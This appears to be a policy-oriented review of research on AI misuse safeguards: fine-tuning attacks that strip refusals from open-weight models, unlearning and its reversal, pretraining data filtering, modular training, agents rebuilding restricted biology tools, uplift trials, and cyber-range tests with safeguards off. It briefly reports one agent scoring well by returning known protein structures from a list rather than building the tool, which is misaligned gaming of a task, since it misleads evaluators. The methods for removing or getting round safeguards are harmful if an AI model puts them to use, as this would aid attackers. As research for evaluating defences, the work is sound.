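A developer can instead assume that attackers will remove the safeguards, and test before release how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often a released model refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what it could do after someone altered it.

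OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. Such an attacker could do extensive extra training but not build an equivalent model from scratch. OpenAI ran the test with the training system it uses for its own reasoning models.

The researchers first reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0%, while its general ability stayed about the same. They then trained the model further on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises. They did not release any of the altered models.

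The comparison model was a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 without refusals. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was well below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was also worse than o3 at hacking.

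OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either area. The group also considered whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

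The safeguards failed completely in this test, and OpenAI released the model because it was not capable enough to be very dangerous without them. That is a sound reason, but it applies only to models below that level of capability. If a developer ran the same test on an open-weight model as capable in biology as Claude Fable 5 and got the same result, that would be an argument against release, and no known form of refusal training would change that.

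Comparing a model with those already available also has a weakness. Each release raises the baseline for judging the next, so a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any single release looking significant. Here, the comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same malicious training. They point out that this led them to underestimate the worst those models could do.

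The test result also depends on the attacker the developer assumes. An attacker in 2027 may have better tools, cheaper computing and new data, and by then the developer can't withdraw the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. Outsiders could then see whether a reassuring result came from a weak model or from the assumption of a weak attacker.

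Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model, other than OpenAI's, whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. A law could reasonably require such tests, because developers already know how to run them, whereas they don't know how to build durable safeguards.

### Fine-tuning services for hosted models

Companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model expose it to some of the same attacks. Qi and colleagues note that customers can remove a closed model's safeguards this way, and that monitoring for it may be difficult. Customers may disguise harmful training data as innocent, and Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting such data as an unsolved problem.

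A host still has more options than the publisher of an open-weight model. It can screen the data before training, and Hossain and colleagues describe further defences that require control of the training. Some change the fine-tuning, for example by mixing in examples of safe behaviour, and others repair the model afterwards. The host can also test the customer's version before deploying it, run classifiers on its answers and close the account. The customer never receives the weights, so the host can still intervene if a customer gets past the first check.

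Tamper-resistant training may be more useful when a host controls fine-tuning than in open-weight models. Hossain and colleagues repeated some of their tests with a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and with only 2% harmful data. After they tuned one defence, Booster, against this attack, it reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A variant of TAR reduced that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full attack, neither defence brought any model below 0.82. A host can limit the length of a training job and filter out most of the harmful data, which would leave an attacker with something closer to the weaker attack.

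## Experiments on removing or withholding hazardous knowledge

Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals because the hazardous knowledge is still in the model. A developer could avoid this weakness by releasing a model that lacks the knowledge. Researchers have tried to make such models either by unlearning, which changes a model that has already learned hazardous material, or by filtering that material out of the pretraining data.

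A model that scores low on a test of hazardous knowledge may lack the knowledge, or may still store it in a form it can no longer use. Retraining helps distinguish the two cases, because a little training on unrelated text can bring back answers that are still in the weights, as it did with TAR. A model that never learned the subject usually needs more data and computing to acquire it, although the artificial model that Rosati and colleagues built was an exception.

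### Unlearning and the WMDP test

In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues published the multiple-choice test that researchers later used to measure TAR and other defences. They also introduced an unlearning method called RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. RMU works by changing a model's activations. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

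L_forget = average of ‖a(x) − c·u‖² over hazardous texts

L_retain = average of ‖a(x) − a₀(x)‖² over ordinary texts

Here a(x) stands for the activations at one chosen layer of the model in training, and a₀(x) for those of the original model. Before training, the researchers choose a random direction u and a fixed number c. The first part of the loss is small when every hazardous text produces activations close to c·u, whatever the text means. Later layers then receive a meaningless signal and cannot compute the answer. The second part keeps the activations for ordinary text close to a₀(x), and α sets its weight.

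RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from about 64% to 31% on the biology questions and from 44% to 28% on the computer security questions. Random guessing would score 25%. Its accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58% to 57%. But the model also lost introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which has many harmless uses.

Later studies recovered much of the knowledge that RMU and similar methods seemed to have removed. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, note that fine-tuning on a few examples can be enough to recover it. This is partly because the loss function rewards the model for scrambling its response to hazardous text without requiring the weights to lose the information, so a small further change can restore the original response.

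Roland and colleagues found the same weakness in a newer method, MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text. MaxEnt made their models much worse at the targeted subjects, but fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of the effect. The researchers say such methods suppress an ability instead of removing it.

Suppression gives little protection once an attacker has the model's weights. It may be more useful in a hosted model, whose users usually can't retrain it, but protection is still limited. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that jailbreaks have also restored unlearned abilities.

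### Filtering in *Deep Ignorance*

If removing knowledge is so difficult, a developer can try never to teach it. For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues pretrained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Some learned from an ordinary collection of text, and others from the same collection without material related to biological threats. The researchers designed a filter with two stages:

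1. A program searched each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these words to need another check, so they stayed in the training data.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and scored how likely each was to contain hazardous material. Documents above a set threshold came out, and the rest went back in.

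Searching for words takes little computing, and the classifier had to process only about one document in 12, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the main part of training, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document the blocklist flagged, 8.4% of the total. In a shorter final phase, they compared this strict approach with the two-stage filter, which deleted 5% of documents instead of 9.4%. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the method discarded many harmless documents.

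A model can do well on the WMDP biology questions without knowing any biology, which made the result harder to measure. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of ability in subjects other than biology.

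The researchers then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology texts for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training far better than models with defences added after pretraining, which generally fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, which is good evidence that filtering had not merely suppressed the knowledge.

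In an announcement from the University of Oxford (2025), Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong as a general claim. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the 550 billion the model was originally trained on, so a determined attacker could train it much further. Rosati and colleagues' later tests, in which the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse, are another reason for caution.

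The attack was also cheap. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as roughly enough to recover the lost ability, whereas *Deep Ignorance* reports that the models withstood that much training. They estimate that a run of 10,000 steps takes about ten hours on an advanced graphics processor and costs around $50, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable training data and knows how to fine-tune a model. Filtering made tampering take many times more steps than earlier defences did, but each step costs so little that almost anyone could still afford the attack.

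### When the prompt supplies the missing information

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions about biological threats, which a language model had written from the abstracts of biology papers, and included a passage with the answer in each prompt. The filtered models answered well because filtering had removed facts about one subject but not the general ability to read and reason.

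A method called circuit breaking did better on this test. Like RMU, it has two objectives, to redirect the activations that harmful text produces and to preserve those that harmless text produces. It therefore interferes with the model's use of hazardous text, even when that text is in the prompt. The two approaches have almost opposite weaknesses.

| Test in *Deep Ignorance* | Data filtering | Circuit breaking |
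|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | Safeguard held | Safeguard quickly failed |
| Up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text | Safeguard largely held | Safeguard failed much sooner |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Safeguard failed | Safeguard held |
| Fine-tuning and an answer in the prompt | Safeguard failed | Safeguard failed |

Models with both defences resisted some attacks better than models with either one alone. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning the model and also supplying an answer in the prompt, and anyone with an open-weight model can do both.

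The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need a model to read it. This makes the weakness less serious, although a model might still help a beginner understand or combine technical papers. A company that hosts its model could even benefit from the weakness by training one filtered model and connecting it to a restricted database when a trusted user needs the missing knowledge.

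The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, expecting this to make the real facts harder to learn. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even inaccurate biology texts made the models better at guessing answers to multiple-choice questions.

### Filtering in gpt-oss

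Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found a form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, a widely used model. They suggest that the results of filtering may depend heavily on how developers implement it.

Developers publish so little about their filters that it is hard to say what went wrong. UK AISI says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but outsiders do not know their current methods or how well these work. For example, a filter may miss documents in other languages or remove too narrow a set of topics. The developer may not discover such a mistake until the end of an expensive training run, and correcting it could mean starting again.

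Different test conditions may also explain part of the difference. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser in its biology tests, and *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models can use information they are given. OpenAI's test is closer to actual misuse because an attacker would also have a browser, but the test without a browser better measures what a model has learned.

The lack of detail also matters for regulation, because a developer that says it filtered its data may have removed a whole field of virology or only a few hundred documents. A law could require the developer to disclose what it removed, how much, and how the model then performed under fine-tuning. These disclosures would not require publishing the hazardous documents.

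### UK AISI's study of protein models

Some of the models most relevant to biological misuse are protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns from sentences. Scientists use them to predict how proteins behave. Developers usually release them as open-weight models. They are much smaller than the leading chatbots, so they are easier to modify.

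Data filtering is the usual safeguard for biological AI models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. This makes it important to know how well filtering survives tampering.

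Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained some on a full collection of proteins and others without viral proteins, then compared models of the same size on three tasks:

- filling in hidden parts of a protein's sequence
- predicting how mutations change the way a protein works
- predicting which distant parts of a protein touch each other

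In the larger models, filtering reduced performance on viral proteins in all three tasks and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect also grew with model size. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the filtered models gained only 36% as much skill at predicting viral mutations as the unfiltered models, but 99% as much for other proteins.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld proteins, which restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. The most expensive case, filling in sequences with the largest model, took 12 to 20 hours on one graphics processor and cost $47 to $79. Even fine-tuning on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed, recovered part of the ability to predict viral mutations.

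Larger models cost more to restore, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. The cost rose roughly in proportion to size between the 650-million and 3-billion-parameter models. If that continued, restoring a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested would cost about $8,000, which a small organisation could still afford. This extrapolation is very rough, because the researchers trained each model only once and tested only one model family.

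The study measured how well the restored models made scientific predictions, not whether they could help someone cause harm, and no benchmark yet translates such predictions into biological risk. It also left out the effort of finding and preparing the withheld data. For proteins that effort is small, because most of the relevant data is public, but it could be much greater if the data were secret or widely scattered.

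One result suggests a role for legal controls. When the researchers withheld only some families of viruses, performance fell mainly on those families, so the models could not easily infer the missing information from related proteins. If governments or databases restricted access to the most dangerous sequences, a filtered model would be harder to restore, and each measure would make the other more useful. But restrictions may come too late for data that is already public.

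Attackers also need the skill to retrain a model, but AI systems are making this less of an obstacle. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, lists removing safeguards from open-weight biological models as one way language models may increase risk. GovAI concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them outright.

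### Rebuilding a restricted tool

A developer can withhold a biological model from everyone except approved scientists. This works only if outsiders cannot build their own version. *ReproBAIT*, by Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues at UK AISI and SecureBio (2026), tested whether AI coding agents could build such a version from a published description.

Each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access. It received training data and either the abstract or full text of a scientific paper, then had 12 hours on one modest graphics processor to design and train a substitute. The researchers scored the substitute as a percentage of the original tool's result on one measure. They tested four agents, three times for each tool and type of description.

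| Tool | Is the original code public? | Average score with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercially sensitive tool that designs molecules | No | 99% to 101%, depending on the agent | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which finds a sequence for a protein of a given shape | Yes | 77% to 110% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | Yes | 0% to 23%, leaving out one agent that did not build the tool | $31.24 |

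The first tool most resembles one with restricted access, because its code is private. All four agents matched it on the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid, but this is an easy measure. A valid molecule may have no useful effect, so the agents reproduced one function of the tool but not necessarily its scientific value.

No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by returning known protein structures from a list instead of training a model to generate new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% on its best attempt, but its structures lacked a common feature of natural proteins. The time limit may have made the task impossible, because the original training code scored zero after 12 hours.

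The agents may also have recalled parts of ProteinMPNN from their training data, since it dates from 2022 and its code is widely available. An automated check found clear or possible signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts to rebuild it, compared with 3 of 24 for the private tool. Results for a well-known tool may therefore overstate how well agents would reproduce a new one.

Giving the agents the full paper instead of the abstract helped only with ProteinMPNN, where it raised the average score from 84.5% to 92.2%. A developer that shortens its published description may therefore gain little protection. The evidence is limited, however, because it covers only three tools and a few attempts at each.

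The experiment supplied the training data, which a real attacker might have to find. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code does not ensure control over what a tool can do, and suggest studying controls on data. Maiwald and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their work on filtering.

Safeguards on the coding agents made some difference, since Claude Fable 5 refused the task when UK AISI tried to test it for *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). But the open-weight Kimi K3 accepted the task and reached 97.7% on its best attempt at ProteinMPNN. As with other kinds of misuse, one model's refusal protects a restricted tool only if comparable models refuse too. UK AISI expects agents to improve at this work, which would make access restrictions easier to get around.

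### Modular training

Another drawback of filtering is that it withholds knowledge from everyone. A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that a developer wants to keep from the public. The developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but training several leading models would be extremely expensive.

Roland and colleagues, working at the software company AE Studio and at Anthropic, developed a cheaper method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It adds small groups of artificial neurons, called modules, to each layer of a model, with one module for each sensitive subject. The rest of the model forms a shared core. The output of each expanded layer is

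h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, GRAM uses the subject of each text to decide which parts of the model may learn from it:

1. When the model reads general text, the core learns from it. Occasionally a random module is on as well, so that the core works with or without the modules.
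2. When the model reads virology text, both the core and the virology module help to predict the next word. The module always learns from the text, but the core does so only some of the time.
3. After training, the developer can leave the virology module on for approved users, and switch it off or delete it for everyone else.

The core learns less from virology text, so most of the specialised knowledge should collect in the module. One training run with four modules produces 16 possible combinations of knowledge.

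The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and on papers and code from four areas: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a subject's module worked about as well as never training on that subject. Producing five versions of the model by filtering the training data would have taken five times as much computing in this experiment.

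GRAM even did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. A filter lets unlabelled virology text through, and the whole model then learns from it. GRAM tends to store what it learns from such text in the virology module, perhaps because that module has already specialised in similar material. With the modules off, the GRAM model was as good at the sensitive subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. This could be valuable in practice, since no developer can label billions of documents perfectly, but neither method removed the knowledge completely.

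The results also improved with scale. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off virology left larger models further behind ordinary models of the same size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, found a similar trend for filtering individual words or parts of words instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, their filter made training about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching the unwanted subject.

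These comparisons are relative, though. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the missing subjects in absolute terms. A very large model without a virology module could be better at virology than a small model with one, and regulators should care about the absolute level of ability.

GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the test was mild. The simulated attacker had about half a million tokens of training data, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could recover part of the missing ability.

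For a hosted model, GRAM could help tell authorised users from others, which is one of the five functions of a legal control. A jailbreak could not reach knowledge in a module that was switched off, although the company would still have to decide whom to trust. Before releasing a model's weights openly, the developer would delete the sensitive modules. Anyone who stole the complete weights would also get the sensitive modules.

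Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. The researchers have not tested it on a model as large as the leading ones, and they do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Their tests measured how well the model predicts text, which is only an indirect guide to whether it could help with an attack.

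### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Filtering and modular training both require a boundary between hazardous knowledge and everything else, and in parts of biology that boundary is fairly clear. A model can write essays, solve equations and explain how cells work without knowing much about modifying dangerous viruses. The boundary is imperfect because vaccine researchers need some of this knowledge, but most users would notice little difference if a model lacked it.

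The filter also has to cover enough of the subject. Casper and colleagues find that filtering has worked better for whole areas of science than for very narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. If a developer removes only the most alarming papers, the model may learn much of the same material from related ones. Filtering prevents harm only if a lack of knowledge is what stops the attacker.

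Computer security has no comparable boundary. To repair a flaw in a program, an engineer has to find it and understand what an attacker could do with it. The engineer may also write code that triggers the flaw to test the repair. An attacker needs the same skills. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an unsolved problem for filtering. Anthropic warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

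Much of the skill needed to break into computers also comes from ordinary programming. A model that has read a great deal of code and can reason about it may find a flaw that wasn't described anywhere in its training data. In the GRAM experiment, the cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the core learned from general code. Switching off the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but this does not show whether a capable coding model would become worse at breaking into computers.

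The weakness that *Deep Ignorance* found is probably more serious here too. Someone attacking a program can often give the model the program's code, which contains the flaw. The model can then run an attempt, read the error messages and try again, learning what it needs as it works. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to get comparable feedback from a laboratory, which is slower and more expensive.

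A company that hosts its model can partly make up for this by checking users and monitoring what they do, but the developer of an open-weight coding model cannot. Removing enough knowledge to prevent hacking would probably make the model much worse at programming, the main reason people would download it.

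## Studies of how much an unprotected model helps an attacker

Losing a safeguard is only as serious as the help the model can then give an attacker. This is why OpenAI could release gpt-oss even though its refusals were easy to remove. To measure this help, researchers test what people can do with models that have some or all of their safeguards off, or what those models can do alone.

### Uplift and its baseline

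Uplift compares a person's chance of success with and without the model:

uplift = P(success with the model and ordinary tools) / P(success with ordinary tools alone)

An uplift ratio means little without the underlying probabilities. A model that raises the chance of success from 1% to 2% and one that raises it from 40% to 80% both give twofold uplift, but the second produces 40 times as many extra successes. Uplift also limits how many attacks a safeguard can prevent. If 5% of attackers would succeed with ordinary tools and 7% with an unprotected model, even a perfect safeguard would stop only two attackers in a hundred.

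How much a model is found to help an attacker depends on which ordinary tools it is compared with. Anthropic compares its models with the internet because it is the most easily accessible alternative. By late 2026, attackers can also download a capable open-weight model, so another model helps them less than a comparison with the internet alone suggests.

Written tests, which put questions to a model and grade the answers, are easy enough to repeat for every release. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation group METR (2026). But a high score does not show whether a beginner could use the answers. Human trials test this by giving one group the model and another group only ordinary tools, but these trials can take months. In an automated run, the model attempts the whole task by itself. Automated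 runs work well for hacking, where everything happens on computers, and much less well for laboratory work.

### Trials of planning and written work

Anthropic has run several trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had 8 to 10 people each and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. As of July 2025, the institute listed no such trial at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

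The trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. But the groups were so small that one or two unusually able people could have changed the average a great deal. Both models are also more than 18 months old.

In 2026, Anthropic ran a related trial of how much Claude Mythos Preview helps people write a virology protocol. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's results, gives average scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of Mythos Preview. People helped by Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those helped by the older Claude Opus 4.6. A protocol with four critical errors would presumably still fail, however.

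UK AISI also asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols. Those using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of written and computer tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, with AI for some and without it for others. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer computer tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. The models dated from the first half of 2025.

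AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The one exception was a long virology task for which the researchers gave all the novices the key scientific paper. Novices without AI scored 58% on it, against 53% for those with AI. A mistake in the instructions makes this result less reliable, but it suggests that much of the uplift elsewhere came from help with finding the right information.

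The models in this study still had safeguards, but 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them. For these tasks, these models were apparently not much less helpful than unprotected versions would have been.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

The research group Active Site tested whether such help carries over to physical work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The people who judged the results did not know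 who had used AI.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance. AI helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. On 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the tasks, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached that point.

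The failure to find a difference is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. After seeing the data, they therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, a modest hindrance, to 2.62.

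The table compares the main trials. Brackets show 95% intervals. Model ages are as of December 2026 and refer to the newest models in each trial.

| Trial | Task | Result with AI, relative to the internet alone | Age of newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Writing a feasible protocol | Odds 4.7 times as high (2.8 to 7.9) | At least 14 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | Written and computer tasks | Odds 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) | About 18 months |
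| Hong and colleagues | Completing three laboratory tasks | Chance 0.79 times as high (0.24 to 2.62) | About 16 months |
| Anthropic | Writing a virology protocol | Average score up to 0.68, against 0.27 | About 8 months |

If an old model gave substantial help, a newer one probably gives at least as much, but a finding of little help may no longer hold. The laboratory result therefore most needs repeating, but no public trial of similar size appears to have tested a model from 2026.

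### Why the bench gives a different answer

Zhang et al. and Hong et al. studied models of about the same age, so the tasks and users, rather than better models, can explain why one team found large uplift and the other found almost none.

A written plan is graded on whether it is correct, but the person carrying it out in a lab also has to notice when cells look unhealthy, keep samples free of contamination and work out why a step failed. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show manual techniques.

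Novices also struggle to recognise bad advice. Models often gave Active Site's participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA, mistakes an expert might have caught. The group with AI placed its first orders sooner than the group without it, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

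It is less clear whether more practice with AI would help. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. However, those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. UK AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates with that statement, and more motivated participants may have both used the model more and worked harder on the rest of the task.

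### The dispute over biological bottlenecks

Sceptics of large uplift argue that a lack of information rarely stops an attacker. They note that much of the information is already public, and that an attacker still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and time to fail repeatedly without being caught. Active Site's trial supports them more than its cautious wording might suggest. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and unlimited attempts, and they did not have to combine their work into one continuous process. About 94% still failed to finish the core tasks. A real attacker would also face the obstacles the researchers removed.

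Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that the tests AI companies had been using did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Those tests arguably left out the physical difficulties of making such weapons. But Epoch AI also thought the danger was plausible and that Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stricter safeguards before anyone knew whether the danger was real.

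One reply to the sceptics is that the evidence ages quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and companies have since released several generations of models. Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on a virology test that includes images, while human experts scored 0.221, according to *Section 2*. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by a co-author of the trial, recommends repeating such trials every six months and advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

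Another reply is that novices may be the wrong people to study. Someone with training already has the hands-on skill that Active Site's participants lacked, and can tell good advice from bad. In work with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments, and the procedure's efficiency rose 79-fold. The procedure was simple and harmless, and nobody measured what the scientists could have achieved without AI, so the result is not an estimate of uplift. But it does show that a model from August 2025 could contribute to laboratory work when competent people carried out the experiments. GovAI calls for pilot studies of expert uplift, which will be much harder to run than studies of novices.

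The size of the possible harm matters too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a deliberately caused pandemic has a 0.1% chance each year and would kill 10 million people, for an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year. If AI raised the chance to 0.14%, it would add 4,000 expected deaths a year, although most decades would still pass without an attack. A trial would need more than 200,000 participants to reliably detect a rise in their success rate from 0.1% to 0.14%.

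This arithmetic cannot show that the risk is large, because nobody knows the starting probability and a 1.4-fold uplift in the lab may not make a pandemic 1.4 times as likely. The people surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, though that would still be a serious increase.

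The sceptics are probably right about novices using the models of mid-2025. Their case is much weaker for trained people using the models of late 2026, a group the public trials have not studied. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. That was a reasonable response to inconclusive evidence, given the possible harm.

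### Cyberattacks with the safeguards off

In hacking, a model can often carry out the whole attack itself. Evaluators test this on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a UK AISI range that imitated a small, weakly defended company network. UK AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no planted way in.

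UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off and no human help, compromised the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
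| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, that it would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network.

It is less certain how far the result applies to other networks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limits that UK AISI gave. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack. One of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than intended. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and had no cloud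 services or real users. The models also had only one narrow goal.

Other limits could make the result an underestimate. UK AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve performance. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test gives no uplift ratio. Still, someone with no hacking skill would have almost no chance against such a network using ordinary tools, so the uplift would be very large if that person could set up the model and leave it to work. A professional would mainly save time and money.

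The security company Irregular also found a sharp improvement. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software and hardware was 39% on hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, a rating for models that can, for example, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. UK AISI said its results supported the rating.

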